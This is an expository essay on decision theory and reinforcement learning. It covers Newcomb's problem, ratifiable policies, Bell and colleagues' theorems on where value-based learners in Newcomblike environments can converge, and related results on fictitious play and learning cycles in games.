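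An outsider can *extract* a model from an agent's choices if those choices determine the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues, Cifuentes and Nayebi all prove versions of this claim, and Harwood and colleagues measure how much an outsider can learn from a single policy. These results are all about behaviour. An outsider can estimate how often the sticky door opens from a card that reads "turn right if r is below 3, otherwise left", but a robot can follow the card without estimating anything.

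The result depends heavily on the choice of goals. An either-or goal in effect tests whether the agent can tell if a probability is above or below some value. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions, so testing each one at 100 thresholds takes 200,000 goals. It is unsurprising that we can recover the probabilities from an agent that gets nearly all of these comparisons right. A process that selects agents for delivering parcels would test few of the probabilities directly. Richens and colleagues reply that many other sets of goals would probably be sufficient, and Cifuentes's simpler goals support that claim. But Nayebi accepts that each set of tasks selects only for the structure it tests.

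The claim that an agent must *store* certain information is stronger. Nayebi's memory theorem supports it, as does the gooder regulator theorem, provided that everything the agent knows about the past passes through its memory. This requirement constrains the agent's structure but leaves open how its memory stores the information. Touchette and Lloyd's theorem requires only that a controller's action depend on the present state, which a wire from a sensor to a motor can achieve without memory or predictions.

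None of these theorems proves that an agent *uses* a model to choose its actions, which is what Thobani requires of a genuine model. Richens and colleagues say that their theorem doesn't show that the agent plans with the model an outsider can extract. To find evidence that an agent uses a model, researchers have to look inside it. For instance, they can alter the part of a neural network that seems to represent the state of a game board, and check whether the network then plays as if the board had changed. An agent may also use a model that its choices don't reveal. If it predicts its environment accurately but plans badly, it will fail too many goals for the theorem to apply, and researchers may be able to find its model only by looking inside it.

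## Ratifiable policies: where value-based learners can settle

The robot's sticky door opens on 30% of pushes, whether the robot usually pushes it or hardly ever does. Other environments respond both to an agent's action and to how likely the agent was to take it. A goalkeeper who has studied a striker's past penalties reacts to the striker's habits as well as to the kick. Bell and colleagues found that in environments like this, standard learning algorithms can settle only on a *ratifiable* policy, one whose actions are all best given that the learner is following that policy.

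Selection in this result happens inside a single learner, which takes an action more often if that action has paid well in the past.

### Newcomb's problem

Newcomblike environments are named after a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb devised and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You see an opaque box and a transparent box containing $1,000. You may take both boxes or only the opaque one. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the opaque box if it expected you to take only that box, and nothing if it expected you to take both.

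| Your choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The case for taking both boxes ("two-boxing") is that your choice can't change what is already in them, and whatever they contain, you get $1,000 more by taking both. The case for taking one ("one-boxing") is that people who do so usually leave with $1,000,000. If the predictor is right 99% of the time, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. One-boxers average more whenever the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time.

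The two arguments correspond to rival theories of rational choice. *Causal decision theory* evaluates an act by what it would bring about, and recommends two-boxing. *Evidential decision theory* evaluates an act by how good it would be to learn that you had done it, which favours one-boxing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* explains that when one-boxers point to their millions, causal theorists reply that the problem rewards irrationality. They can accept that it would be wise to become disposed to one-box before the predictor makes its prediction, and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes have been filled.

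*Newcomb's Problem*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, quotes Nozick's remark that the people he asked "seem to divide almost evenly", with each side thinking the other silly. Philosophers still disagree. In PhilPeople's 2020 *Survey Results*, 39% of the 1,071 respondents to the question favoured two boxes, 31% favoured one, and most of the rest gave some other answer.

### Ratifiable decisions

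The philosopher Richard Jeffrey, who developed evidential decision theory, came to accept that one-boxing was a mistake. In 1983 he proposed a remedy that kept causation out of his theory. Joyce's encyclopedia entry *Jeffrey, Richard Carl* gives Jeffrey's maxim as "choose for the person one expects to be once one has chosen". Suppose you have decided to take only the opaque box. You are now almost sure that it contains $1 million, so you should prefer to take both. If you have decided to take both, you are almost sure that the opaque box is empty, but taking both is still $1,000 better, so only the decision to take both boxes is ratifiable.

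Skyrms (1990), in *Ratifiability and the Logic of Decision*, gives a precise definition. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

U(A | A) ≥ U(B | A).

Here U(B | A) is the expected utility of doing B, calculated with the probabilities you would have after learning that you will do A. If the predictor is 99% accurate and utility is measured in dollars, one-boxing fails because U(one | one) is 990,000, which is less than U(both | one) at 991,000. Two-boxing passes because U(both | both) is 11,000, which is more than U(one | both) at 10,000.

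Jeffrey proposed discarding every unratifiable option and then picking the best of the rest. This assumed that once you know what you have chosen, carrying out the choice gives you no further evidence about the predictor. Critics attacked this assumption, and Joyce reports that Jeffrey gave up ratifiability as a solution to Newcomb's problem. Many causal decision theorists adopted ratifiability.

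Whether rationality requires a ratifiable choice is still in dispute. Sometimes no option is ratifiable. The blog post *Back to ratificationism?* describes a case where you may open either a black box or a white box. If a predictor expects you to open the black box, it puts $1 million in the white one and $2 in the black one. If it expects you to open the white box, it puts $1,000 in the black one and $1 in the white one. Once you decide to open either box, you expect more money from the other.

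Suppose you can also open neither box and collect 1 cent, and the predictor leaves both boxes empty if it foresees this. Opening neither box is then the only ratifiable option, even though anyone who decides to open a box can expect at least a dollar. The post addresses both difficulties by counting being undecided between the boxes, in some definite proportion, as a separate option.

Other philosophers have loosened the requirement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal by Dmitri Gallow and David Barnett to measure degrees of ratifiability. With two options, A's degree is U(A | A) − U(B | A). With a perfect predictor, opening the white box falls short by $999 and opening the black box by $999,998, so on this measure you should open the white one. Pruss (2025) considers a choice between two ice cream flavours, where your choice is evidence about whether you carry a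 terrible gene that also affects which flavour tastes better to you. Whichever you choose, you will be glad of the choice before you taste anything. Pruss takes this as a sign that neither choice is wrong.

Bell and colleagues' theorem doesn't settle this dispute, because it predicts how learners will behave, not how they should. Jeffrey's distinction between a decision and the act it selects also applies naturally to their learners. The policy is the decision, and the action the learner draws from it is the act.

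### Environments that respond to a policy

Bell and colleagues begin with a driverless car that has to balance speed against safety. Suppose its engineers test it by having it choose at random each day between careful and aggressive driving. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same either way. Careful driving will presumably win this test, because the fall in accidents is worth the longer journeys. But if the company then sells thousands of cars that always drive carefully, other drivers will learn that these cars give way and will cut in front of them. Journeys will become much longer, and some of the safety benefit will disappear. Human drivers have reportedly taken advantage of cautious driverless cars in this way.

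Recommendation systems are another example. A viewer may want to watch a cat video but decide against it because they know the system would then recommend dozens more. The success of a recommendation therefore depends partly on the system's policy.

The standard model of such problems is the *Markov decision process*, in which the chance of each next state and reward depends only on the current state and the action. In a *Newcomblike decision process*, or NDP, this chance may also depend on the policy π. The next state is T(s, a, π), and the reward for reaching state s′ is R(s, a, s′, π). Both may be random, and both are defined even for actions that π never takes. We can therefore ask what would happen if a car with a reputation for caution drove aggressively for once, and ratifiability requires such comparisons.

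A policy is optimal if it has the highest expected total reward, giving less weight to later rewards and taking into account how the environment responds to the policy. Most of Bell and colleagues' examples have a single state, so actions have no later consequences and only the immediate reward matters.

Bell and colleagues knew that these learners weren't designed for NDPs, but studied them because the algorithms are highly developed and most real environments are only partly Newcomblike. On a road, for example, much of what happens depends on what the car does at that moment, regardless of its reputation.

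### How a value-based learner works

A value-based learner keeps a Q-value for each action in each state, which is its estimate of the future reward from taking that action there. In *Q-learning*, a learner that takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′ makes the update

Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′)].

The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. The *discount factor* γ reduces the weight of later rewards, and the *learning rate* α determines how far the estimate moves. When there is only one state and γ is 0, the update becomes

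Q(a) ← (1 − α) Q(a) + α r.

If an action has a Q-value of 8 and then yields a reward of 10, a learning rate of 0.1 moves the Q-value to 0.9 × 8 + 0.1 × 10 = 8.2. If the learning rate is 1/n on the nth trial of an action, the Q-value is the average of the action's rewards so far.

The learner also needs a rule for turning Q-values into choices. An *epsilon-greedy* learner takes the action with the highest Q-value with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise tries one of the others at random. A *softmax* learner takes action a with probability

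exp(Q(a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(b)/β), summed over all actions b,

where β is the *temperature*. If two actions have Q-values of 5 and 7, the learner takes the better-looking one 55% of the time at a temperature of 10, 88% of the time at a temperature of 1, and almost always at a temperature of 0.1. Designers usually lower ε or β as training goes on, so that the learner explores widely at first and later acts on what it has learned.

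A learner of this kind has a Q-value for each action but none for its policy as a whole. If every action yields less reward when the learner becomes more predictable, all its Q-values will fall, but it can't tell from them that the change of policy was the cause.

### Newcomb's problem for a learner

Bell and colleagues' version of Newcomb's problem uses smaller prizes. The predictor knows the learner's policy but not which action the learner will draw from it. Let p be the probability of one-boxing. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, so one-boxing pays 10 with probability p and otherwise 0, while two-boxing pays 15 with probability p and otherwise 5. One-boxing is therefore worth 10p on average, and two-boxing is worth

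15p + 5(1 − p) = 5 + 10p.

The policy as a whole earns

p × 10p + (1 − p)(5 + 10p) = 5 + 5p.

| Probability of one-boxing | One-boxing is worth | Two-boxing is worth | The policy earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 14 | 9.5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The optimal policy is to one-box every time, which earns 10. But two-boxing is worth 5 more in every row, so any policy that ever one-boxes takes an inferior action. The only ratifiable policy is to two-box every time, and it earns 5.

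A learner that one-boxes 90% of the time earns 14 on average when it two-boxes and 9 when it one-boxes. If it responds by two-boxing half the time, its average reward drops from 9.5 to 7.5. Two-boxing still pays 5 more than one-boxing, so a learner following its Q-values will two-box even more often. Each shift would raise its average reward if the predictor's behaviour stayed fixed, but that behaviour changes with the learner's policy, so the average falls.

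The driverless car is in a similar position, with careful driving as two-boxing and assertive driving as one-boxing. At any given moment, the car does better by driving carefully, however often other drivers cut in, but they cut in more often the more reliably careful it is.

### Only a ratifiable policy can be the limit

Bell and colleagues' main theorem, Theorem 2, assumes two things about the learner:

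1. It is *greedy in the limit*. For any margin δ, however small, the probability of taking an action whose Q-value is at least δ below the highest one shrinks to zero.
2. Its Q-values are *accurate in the limit*. If the learner's policy converges to a policy π∞, its Q-values converge to the true values of the actions under π∞.

If the policy of such a learner converges, then the limit π∞ is ratifiable in every state that the learner visits infinitely often.

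To prove this, suppose that the policy converges to π∞ and that, under π∞, some action b is worth δ less than the best action in the same state. Because the Q-values are accurate in the limit, they eventually all come within δ/4 of the true values. From then on, the Q-value of b is at least δ/2 below the highest one. Because the learner is greedy in the limit, the probability that it takes b shrinks to zero. Since its policy converges to π∞, π∞ must take b with probability zero. The same argument applies to every other inferior action, so π∞ takes only the best actions.

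In Newcomb's problem, for example, a learner can't settle on one-boxing 90% of the time. Its Q-values would approach 9 for one-boxing and 14 for two-boxing, so a greedy learner would stop one-boxing.

The greedy condition holds, for instance, if ε shrinks to zero. To satisfy the accuracy condition, the learner has to keep trying every action. Bell and colleagues proved that this is enough for Q-learning and two of its relatives when the learner stores its Q-values in a table, its learning rates shrink at a suitable speed, and the environment is *continuous*, meaning that a small change of policy makes only a small difference to the rewards and transitions. As the policy approaches its limit, the rewards approach those of the limit policy, and the learner's older experience loses its influence. The theorem itself also covers learners that estimate Q-values with a neural network, if the estimates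 become accurate.

A learner can keep exploring forever and still be greedy in the limit. For example, an epsilon-greedy learner that explores with probability 1/t at step t explores about 14 times on average in its first million steps, and the total keeps growing without bound.

The theorem restricts where a learner can settle but doesn't guarantee that it will settle, and in some environments the learner never does. This selection theorem starts from part of the learner's internal structure, its Q-values and a rule for using them, and derives a fact about its behaviour. The regulator theorems about memory instead start from successful behaviour and derive what the agent must store.

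### Why a ratifiable policy always exists

The theorem would be of little use if no policy were ratifiable, but Theorem 3 states that every continuous NDP has at least one ratifiable policy.

With one state and two actions, a graph is enough to prove that a ratifiable policy exists. Let p be the probability of taking action a, and let the curve show the value of a minus the value of the other action, b, as p goes from 0 to 1. If the curve is at or below zero when p is 0, always taking b is ratifiable. If it is at or above zero when p is 1, always taking a is ratifiable. Otherwise the curve starts above zero and ends below it. Since the environment is continuous, the curve has no jumps, so it must cross zero somewhere. The two actions are equally good at that value of p, so taking a with probability p and b otherwise is ratifiable.

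For the general case, Bell and colleagues fix the environment's response to a policy π, which leaves an ordinary Markov decision process. The policy is ratifiable if it is optimal in that process. Kakutani's 1941 fixed-point theorem guarantees that a ratifiable policy exists. The theorem applies partly because the set of optimal policies for each π is nonempty and contains every mixture of its members. It also requires continuity, which ensures that as π approaches a limit, any limit of the corresponding optimal policies is optimal for the limiting π.

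The puzzle *Death in Damascus* shows why the policies have to include random ones. Death will come for you tomorrow, and you can stay in Damascus or flee to Aleppo. He has predicted your choice and will go to the city where he expects to find you. Whichever city you choose, you should switch to the other, so neither choice is ratifiable.

In Bell and colleagues' version, you stay with probability p, Death goes to Damascus with the same probability, and surviving is worth 10. Staying is then worth 10(1 − p) and fleeing is worth 10p. They are equal when p is one half, which is the only ratifiable policy. The policy as a whole earns

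p × 10(1 − p) + (1 − p) × 10p = 20p(1 − p),

which also peaks at one half. The ratifiable policy is therefore optimal here. It earns 5, while always staying and always fleeing both earn 0.

If the environment isn't continuous, there may be no ratifiable policy. Suppose Death always goes to the city you are more likely to choose, and to Damascus if both are equally likely. The other city is then always better, so a ratifiable policy would have to choose it every time, but then Death would go there too. Bell and colleagues expect many real environments to be continuous, because others can usually learn an agent's probabilities only by watching samples of its actions. For example, if Death spied on you on three earlier occasions and went to the city you chose most often, he would go to Damascus with probability 3p² − 2p³, which is continuous in p, your probability of going there.

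A ratifiable policy can perform very poorly. Suppose the predictor who fills the black and white boxes predicts each box with the same probability that you open it. The only ratifiable policy opens the black box about once in a thousand times, which makes both boxes worth about $999. Tossing a fair coin to choose a box would earn about $250,000 on average. A learner couldn't settle on the coin toss, because the white box would then be worth about $500,000 and the black one only $501.

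### Games against a copy

An NDP can have several ratifiable policies. Suppose a learner chooses between actions a and b, and another player draws an action from the same policy. Each receives 2 if both choose a, 1 if both choose b, and nothing if they differ. If the policy chooses a with probability p, the learner's expected reward is 2p for a and 1 − p for b.

| Ratifiable policy | a is worth | b is worth | The policy earns |
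|---|---|---|---|
| Always a | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Always b | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| a with probability 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

The optimal policy is ratifiable, but so are two worse ones, and Theorem 2 doesn't determine which of the three a learner will reach. A learner that chooses action a less than a third of the time will find that action b gives a higher reward, even though always choosing a would give twice the reward of always choosing b.

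Skyrms uses a puzzle with the same payoffs, in which a "nice demon" rewards you for doing what it predicted. If you think there is a 90% chance that it predicted the act worth 1, you expect 0.9 from that act and 0.2 from the act worth 2. So you choose the act worth 1, and your choice is ratifiable.

Game theorists would pick out the same three policies. In a *Nash equilibrium*, each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. Bell and colleagues note that when a learner plays a symmetric game against an opponent who follows the same policy, the policy is ratifiable exactly when it is a Nash equilibrium for both players to follow it. Their version of Newcomb's problem is such a game. One-boxing corresponds to cooperating and two-boxing to defecting, and the payoffs of 15, 10, 5 and 0 are those of a prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation is better for both players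 than mutual defection, but each does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, so two-boxing is the only ratifiable policy.

A related result holds in zero-sum games, where one player's gain is the other's loss. A policy can be ratifiable against an opponent who sees it and responds as well as possible only if it secures the best guaranteed result. In rock-paper-scissors, this means playing each move with probability one third. Bell and colleagues report that some value-based learners do learn this policy, which is also optimal.

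But an NDP need not be a game. Game theory usually assumes that the other players respond rationally, whereas the environment in an NDP can respond to a policy in any way. Bell and colleagues consider this an advantage for modelling traffic, because people don't reason well about unlikely disasters such as crashes and have only a rough idea of how a driverless car behaves.

### When the learner stops exploring

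If a learner stops trying an action, its Q-value for that action may stay wrong forever. Theorem 5 covers this case. It requires accurate Q-values only for the actions the learner takes infinitely often, so its conclusion is weaker. If the policy converges, the limit is *weakly ratifiable*, which means all the actions it takes are equally good, though actions it never takes may be better.

A policy that always takes the same action is weakly ratifiable because it takes no other action whose value would have to be equal. This includes one-boxing in Newcomb's problem. Suppose an epsilon-greedy learner begins with Q-values of 6 for one-boxing and 4 for two-boxing, has a learning rate of 0.1 and explores with probability 1/t² at step t. On average it will explore fewer than two times in total. Its Q-value for one-boxing will rise towards 10. Two-boxing would then pay about 15, but each trial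 moves the estimate only a tenth of the way there, so raising the estimate from 4 to above 10 would take eight trials. The learner will very probably one-box forever and earn twice as much as one that explored thoroughly.

This learner succeeds only because its low estimate for two-boxing goes uncorrected. If the initial Q-values had been swapped, it would very probably have settled on two-boxing. Too little exploration can also leave a learner stuck with a bad action in an ordinary environment, so limiting exploration isn't a general solution.

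Some optimal policies aren't even weakly ratifiable. In another of Bell and colleagues' examples, action a is worth 1 − 100(p − ½)² and action b is worth −100(p − ½)², where p is the probability of taking a. Both values fall as p moves away from ½, and the best policy takes a with probability 0.505 and earns about 0.5. But a is always worth 1 more than b, so no policy that mixes the two is weakly ratifiable. A learner that settles must therefore always take a, which earns −24, or always take b, which earns −25.

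### Predictors that foresee the act

In most versions of Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself with a fixed accuracy, even if the agent randomises. Bell and colleagues point out that this version is an ordinary Markov decision process. With their prizes and a predictor that is right 90% of the time, one-boxing yields 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average and two-boxing yields 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 15 = 6, whatever the learner's policy. A value-based learner that keeps exploring will learn this and take one box.

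Experiments fit this account. *Reinforcement Learning in Conflicting Environments for Autonomous Vehicles* (2016) tested SARSA, a close relative of Q-learning, on a robot version of Newcomb's problem. The learner came to take the action with the highest expected utility.

The same learning rule can lead to one-boxing or two-boxing, depending on what the predictor knows. A Q-value is an average of the rewards that followed an action. If the predictor foresees the act, the box is usually full when the learner one-boxes and empty when it two-boxes, and the averages reflect the difference. If the predictor knows only the policy, the box is equally likely to be full whichever action the learner draws, so the average reward for two-boxing is higher by 5.

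Jeffrey's sense of "ratifiable" differs from Bell and colleagues' when the predictor foresees the act. One-boxing is not ratifiable in Jeffrey's sense, because someone who has decided to one-box expects a full box and would gain by taking both boxes. That comparison holds the contents of the box fixed while the act changes. Bell and colleagues hold only the policy fixed, so the contents can vary with the act, and one-boxing is ratifiable by their definition.

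Bell and colleagues think a predictor who knows only the policy is more realistic for AI systems. A program can choose its actions with pseudo-random numbers, and someone who has read its source code may know the probabilities but not the outcome of each draw.

Their model also allows for cases in between, where the predictor foresees the act with probability c and otherwise fills the box with probability p. One-boxing is then worth 10c + 10(1 − c)p and two-boxing is worth 5 + 10(1 − c)p, a difference of 10c − 5. The only ratifiable policy is therefore to one-box every time if c is above one half and to two-box every time if c is below it. The policy as a whole earns 5 + 5p whatever c is, so one-boxing is always optimal, but a learner that keeps exploring can settle on it when c is above one half and not when c is below.

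## When the learner never settles

A value-based learner may never settle on a ratifiable policy, even when one exists. Bell and colleagues found environments in which the learner can't follow the only ratifiable policy, and others in which learning drives the learner's policy away from the ratifiable one.

### An epsilon-greedy learner in Damascus

In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to stay or flee with equal probability. An epsilon-greedy learner can't do this, because with probability 1 − ε it takes the action with the higher Q-value. As ε shrinks, its policy at each step comes close to always staying or always fleeing, and neither is ratifiable. So if the learner keeps exploring, its policy can't converge.

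Suppose the learner explores 1% of the time and favours Damascus. Death goes there 99% of the time, so staying is worth 0.1 and fleeing to Aleppo is worth 9.9. The Q-value for staying falls and the occasional escape raises the Q-value for fleeing, until the learner favours Aleppo. Death then goes to Aleppo, and the same process shifts the learner's preference back to Damascus.

If the Q-values are averages of all past rewards, the learner spends about half its days in each city. On a day when it stays with probability p, it has a p(1 − p) chance of staying and surviving, and the same chance of fleeing and surviving. The two actions therefore earn about the same total over time, so the one the learner has taken more often has the lower average, and the learner switches to the other. Over time its choices look like those of the ratifiable policy, but each day Death knows which city it favours.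 The learner earns about 0.2 a day, while someone who tossed a fair coin every day would earn 5.

### The Repellor Problem

A softmax learner can mix its actions even at a low temperature. At a temperature of 0.1, it takes the better of two actions two thirds of the time if their Q-values differ by 0.07. Bell and colleagues designed the Repellor Problem to show that being able to mix isn't always enough for a learner to settle.

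The problem has one state and three actions, which the learner takes with probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃. If any of these is 1/4 or less, action 1 is worth p₂, action 2 is worth p₃ and action 3 is worth p₁. If all three are above 1/4, each action also earns a bonus of K times its own probability, where

K = 4 × 13³ × (p₁ − ¼)(p₂ − ¼)(p₃ − ¼).

At the even mixture, K is about 5.09 and every action is worth 2.03. This mixture is the only ratifiable policy, and it is optimal. Any policy that gives some action a probability of 1/4 or less earns under 0.33.

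Suppose the probabilities shift slightly, to 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The actions are then worth 2.051, 2.000 and 2.010. Action 1, which the learner already favours, is now the best, so learning makes it more likely still. Once another action's probability falls to 1/4, the bonus disappears. Action 3 is then the best reply to a learner that favours action 1, action 2 to one that favours action 3, and action 1 to one that favours action 2.

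By Theorem 6, the policy of a softmax learner in this problem almost surely never converges. This holds if the learner explores forever, uses the same learning rate for all actions and lowers its temperature to zero, and if the rewards are random enough that no two Q-values are ever exactly equal.

Only the even mixture is ratifiable, so the proof needs to rule out convergence to it. Let d be the gap between the highest and lowest of the three probabilities. Close to the even mixture K is at least 4, so the most likely action is worth at least 4d − d = 3d more than the least likely one. In each of the other two pairs, the more likely action is worth at most d less than its partner. Summed over the three pairs, the more likely actions are ahead by at least d. At a low temperature, d is much larger than the differences in Q-values that produce it, so the next updates increase those differences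 on average. Random rewards keep disturbing the balance, and nothing restores it. Bell and colleagues prove that such a process converges to perfect balance with probability zero.

This argument requires the temperature to fall. If it stayed above about 1.5, small differences in Q-values would affect the policy too little to reinforce themselves. The even mixture would then be stable, but the learner would never become greedy.

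### Cooling slowly enough

Softmax learners do settle in many other problems. Bell and colleagues tested them on Asymmetric Death in Damascus, in which meeting Death in Aleppo is worth 5 instead of 0. If the learner goes to Aleppo with probability q, staying in Damascus is worth 10q and going to Aleppo is worth

5q + 10(1 − q) = 10 − 5q.

These are equal when q is 2/3, which is the only ratifiable policy. Overall, the policy earns 20q − 15q², which also peaks at 2/3, where it earns 6.67. Always going to Aleppo earns 5. The uneven odds make the experiment easier to interpret, because a softmax learner at a high temperature chooses almost evenly regardless of what it has learned.

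In the experiment, the temperature at step n was 1/nᶜ, so a larger c meant faster cooling. Each run lasted 5,000 steps. The experimenters tried multiples of 0.025 as values of c, with 20,000 runs for each, and every multiple of 0.005 between 0.5 and 0.55, with 510,000 runs for each. They counted a run as successful if the final Q-value for Aleppo was at least 5.5, a threshold that separates learners near the mixture from those that always go to Aleppo.

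The learner reliably reached the mixture if it cooled slowly enough. Suppose that after 5,000 steps, bad luck has left the Q-value for Damascus 0.1 below the one for Aleppo. If c is 0.3, the temperature is 0.078 and the learner still goes to Damascus 22% of the time, so it can soon correct the error. If c is 0.5, the temperature is 0.014 and it goes there about once in 1,200 steps. The success rate also had a kink at c = 0.5, which Bell and colleagues are confident is real but don't explain.

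### Rock-paper-scissors with costly losses

Learners may also fail to settle in loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, where a win is worth 1, a draw 0 and a loss −10, and the opponent draws its move from the learner's own policy. The only ratifiable policy is to play each move a third of the time, which earns an average of (1 + 0 − 10)/3 = −3 a round, the least any policy can earn. Playing the same move every time is optimal, because it always leads to a draw and earns 0. But it isn't ratifiable. If the learner always played rock, for example, switching to paper would win every time.

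Bell and colleagues conjecture that softmax learners don't converge in this game, even if their temperature falls slowly. They also believe that for epsilon-greedy learners even the long-run frequency of each move never settles. They proved neither claim, and their evidence is five runs of each kind of learner, with average past rewards as Q-values. The softmax learner's temperature was 1/log t at step t, and the epsilon-greedy learner explored 1% of the time. The epsilon-greedy runs swung from one move to another, and the swings took longer and longer.

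Settling would be worse for this learner than cycling. While it favours one move and explores 1% of the time, it loses about 0.09 a round. Under the ratifiable policy, it would lose 3 a round.

### Fictitious play

Game theorists have studied a close relative of these learners, *fictitious play*, since George Brown introduced it in 1951. Each player treats the frequencies of the opponent's past moves as probabilities and plays the best response to them. This resembles epsilon-greedy learning from average rewards, except that the player calculates what each move would earn instead of having to try it. If fictitious play converges, it converges to a Nash equilibrium, much as a value-based learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy.

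Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the frequencies do converge to an equilibrium in every two-player zero-sum game. *Tie-breaking Agnostic Lower Bound for Fictitious Play* (Wang, 2025) describes the pattern in ordinary rock-paper-scissors, where a loss subtracts as many points as a win adds. Both players play rock once, paper three times, scissors five times, rock seven times and so on. The 10th run makes up 19% of the 100 rounds played by then, and the 100th makes up 2% of 10,000. Each run changes the frequencies less than the one before, so the frequency of each move approaches one third.

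Convergence can still be slow. Samuel Karlin conjectured in 1959 that the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/√t after t rounds. Wang disproved this with a game in which each player has ten moves to choose from and the error shrinks no faster than 1/∛t. At that rate, reducing the error tenfold takes about a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times as many at Karlin's rate.

With loss-averse payoffs, the runs grow much faster. Scissors would lose every round while the players play rock and win every round while they then play paper, but it takes ten wins to make up for each loss. The players switch to scissors only after playing paper for about ten times as long as they played rock. Each run is about ten times as long as the one before, so by its end it makes up about 90% of all rounds so far. The frequency of rock across all rounds reaches 90% at the end of a run of rock,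 falls to 9% by the end of the next run, and is below 1% when rock returns.

Lloyd Shapley discovered this kind of cycle in 1964, in a game with two players and three moves each. Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) write in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that his example overturned the common belief that learning justifies expecting people to play Nash equilibria. Ganzfried (2022), in *Random Initialization Solves Shapley's Fictitious Play Counterexample*, proposed solving the problem with a random start. But Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that cycles like Shapley's attract a region of starting points, so a random start within that region wouldn't help.

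In *Learning in Games with Unstable Equilibria*, Benaïm, Hofbauer and Hopkins (2009) use a test for games like rock-paper-scissors, in which a large population plays against itself and draws are worth 0. Under a continuous version of fictitious play, a fully mixed equilibrium is unstable if its payoff is below 0 and stable otherwise. The payoff is 0 in the ordinary game and −3 in the loss-averse one. When the equilibrium is unstable and players give equal weight to all past rounds, the frequencies typically never settle.

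Gaivão and Peixe (2019) proved in *Periodic attractor in the discrete time best-response dynamics* that when rock-paper-scissors players give recent rounds more weight, play from almost every starting point approaches a repeating cycle. If each new round has a weight of 1%, their formula gives a shortest cycle of 690 rounds for the loss-averse payoffs, with 230 rounds of each move.

These results make the conjecture about loss-averse rock-paper-scissors very plausible, but they don't prove it. They assume that players can evaluate every move in every round, whereas a value-based learner finds out about a move only by making it, and its rewards are noisy. A softmax learner's temperature also keeps changing. Such differences may not matter much, since Biggar and Papadimitriou prove that a cycle is stable under continuous fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic,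 another standard model of learning and evolution.

### Which frequencies are possible

Even when a policy never converges, the share of time the learner spends on each action may converge, as in Damascus. Bell and colleagues proved three theorems about these shares for single-state problems and learners whose exploration shrinks to zero. The theorems depend on an action's *standing value*, which is what the action earns when the learner always takes it.

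By Theorem 7, if the shares converge, all actions with a positive share have the same standing value. As exploration dies out, nearly every time the learner takes an action, it is following a policy that almost always takes that action. The action's Q-value therefore approaches its standing value, and the learner abandons any action whose standing value is lower than another's. In Newcomb's problem, the standing values are 10 for one-boxing and 5 for two-boxing, so a learner can't divide its time between them in fixed shares.

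By Theorem 8, it is also true that when several actions have a positive share, none of them can be strictly better than every alternative while the learner favours it. Suppose a learner with two actions plays against a copy of itself, and each earns 1 if their actions match and 0 if they don't. Both actions have a standing value of 1, so Theorem 7 allows any division between them. But while the learner favours one action, trying the other earns almost nothing. Each time the learner returns to an action, it has some minimum chance of never leaving again, so it eventually stays with one.

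Theorem 9 concerns an action that the learner keeps trying but whose share falls to zero. The theorem assumes that nearly all of these trials happen while the learner favours one of the common actions. The rare action then either has a lower standing value than the common ones, or earns no more than that standing value when the learner tries it while favouring at least one of them.

An epsilon-greedy learner in Asymmetric Death in Damascus shows how an action can stay rare even though it looks attractive. The learner usually goes to Aleppo, which it values at 5. A trial visit to Damascus earns about 10, and enough of these visits raise the Q-value for Damascus above 5. The learner then starts to favour Damascus, but Death follows, and a few visits that earn nothing bring the Q-value back down. These episodes never stop, so the policy doesn't converge, but they become rarer as exploration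 does. The learner ends up in Aleppo nearly all the time, earning about 5 a day instead of the 6.67 that a softmax learner can reach.

The theorems rule out some shares without guaranteeing that the others will occur. In loss-averse rock-paper-scissors, every move has a standing value of 0 and loses to another move, so equal shares satisfy all three theorems. But the experiments suggest that an epsilon-greedy learner's shares never converge.

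### What selection can favour without a fixed policy

Even when no policy lasts, selection can determine which actions remain in use. Benaïm and colleagues give an example in which it eliminates the action the equilibrium uses most. Their game is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which a win is worth 1 and a loss −3, with an added move called "Dumb". Dumb earns −0.1 against the ordinary moves and 0 against itself, while an ordinary move earns 0.1 against Dumb. The only Nash equilibrium plays Dumb 85% of the time. From almost every starting point, however, learning leads away from this equilibrium and towards a cycle of rock, paper and scissors in which Dumb is no longer played.

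If players give more weight to recent rounds, the cycle runs at a steady speed and average play can converge, even though the players' choices keep changing. In the games that Benaïm and colleagues analyse, this average is often close to the Nash equilibrium, so an observer who saw only the average could wrongly conclude that the players had settled. Players also earn more in the cycle than at the equilibrium. With loss-averse payoffs, they earn about 0 a round instead of −3.

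People sometimes cycle this way too. In *Cycles and Instability in a Rock-Paper-Scissors Population Game*, Cason, Friedman and Hopkins (2013) had groups of eight students play three games with the same equilibrium. Theory predicts that the equilibrium is stable in one game and unstable in the other two. For three minutes, each player could continuously adjust a mixture of the three moves while watching the payoff of every mixture against the group's average. Cycles were larger in the unstable games, and reversing the order in which the moves beat each other reversed the direction of the cycles. Average play was closer to the predicted average of the cycle than to the equilibrium. But cycles also persisted in the stable game, where theory predicts they will die out, and they were weak or absent when the students moved in separate rounds.

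Biggar and Papadimitriou support treating the stable outcomes of learning, whether equilibria or cycles, as a game's solution. By this standard, selection can favour a repeating sequence of actions without favouring any single policy. Biggar and Papadimitriou also give an efficient test of whether a particular cycle is stable.

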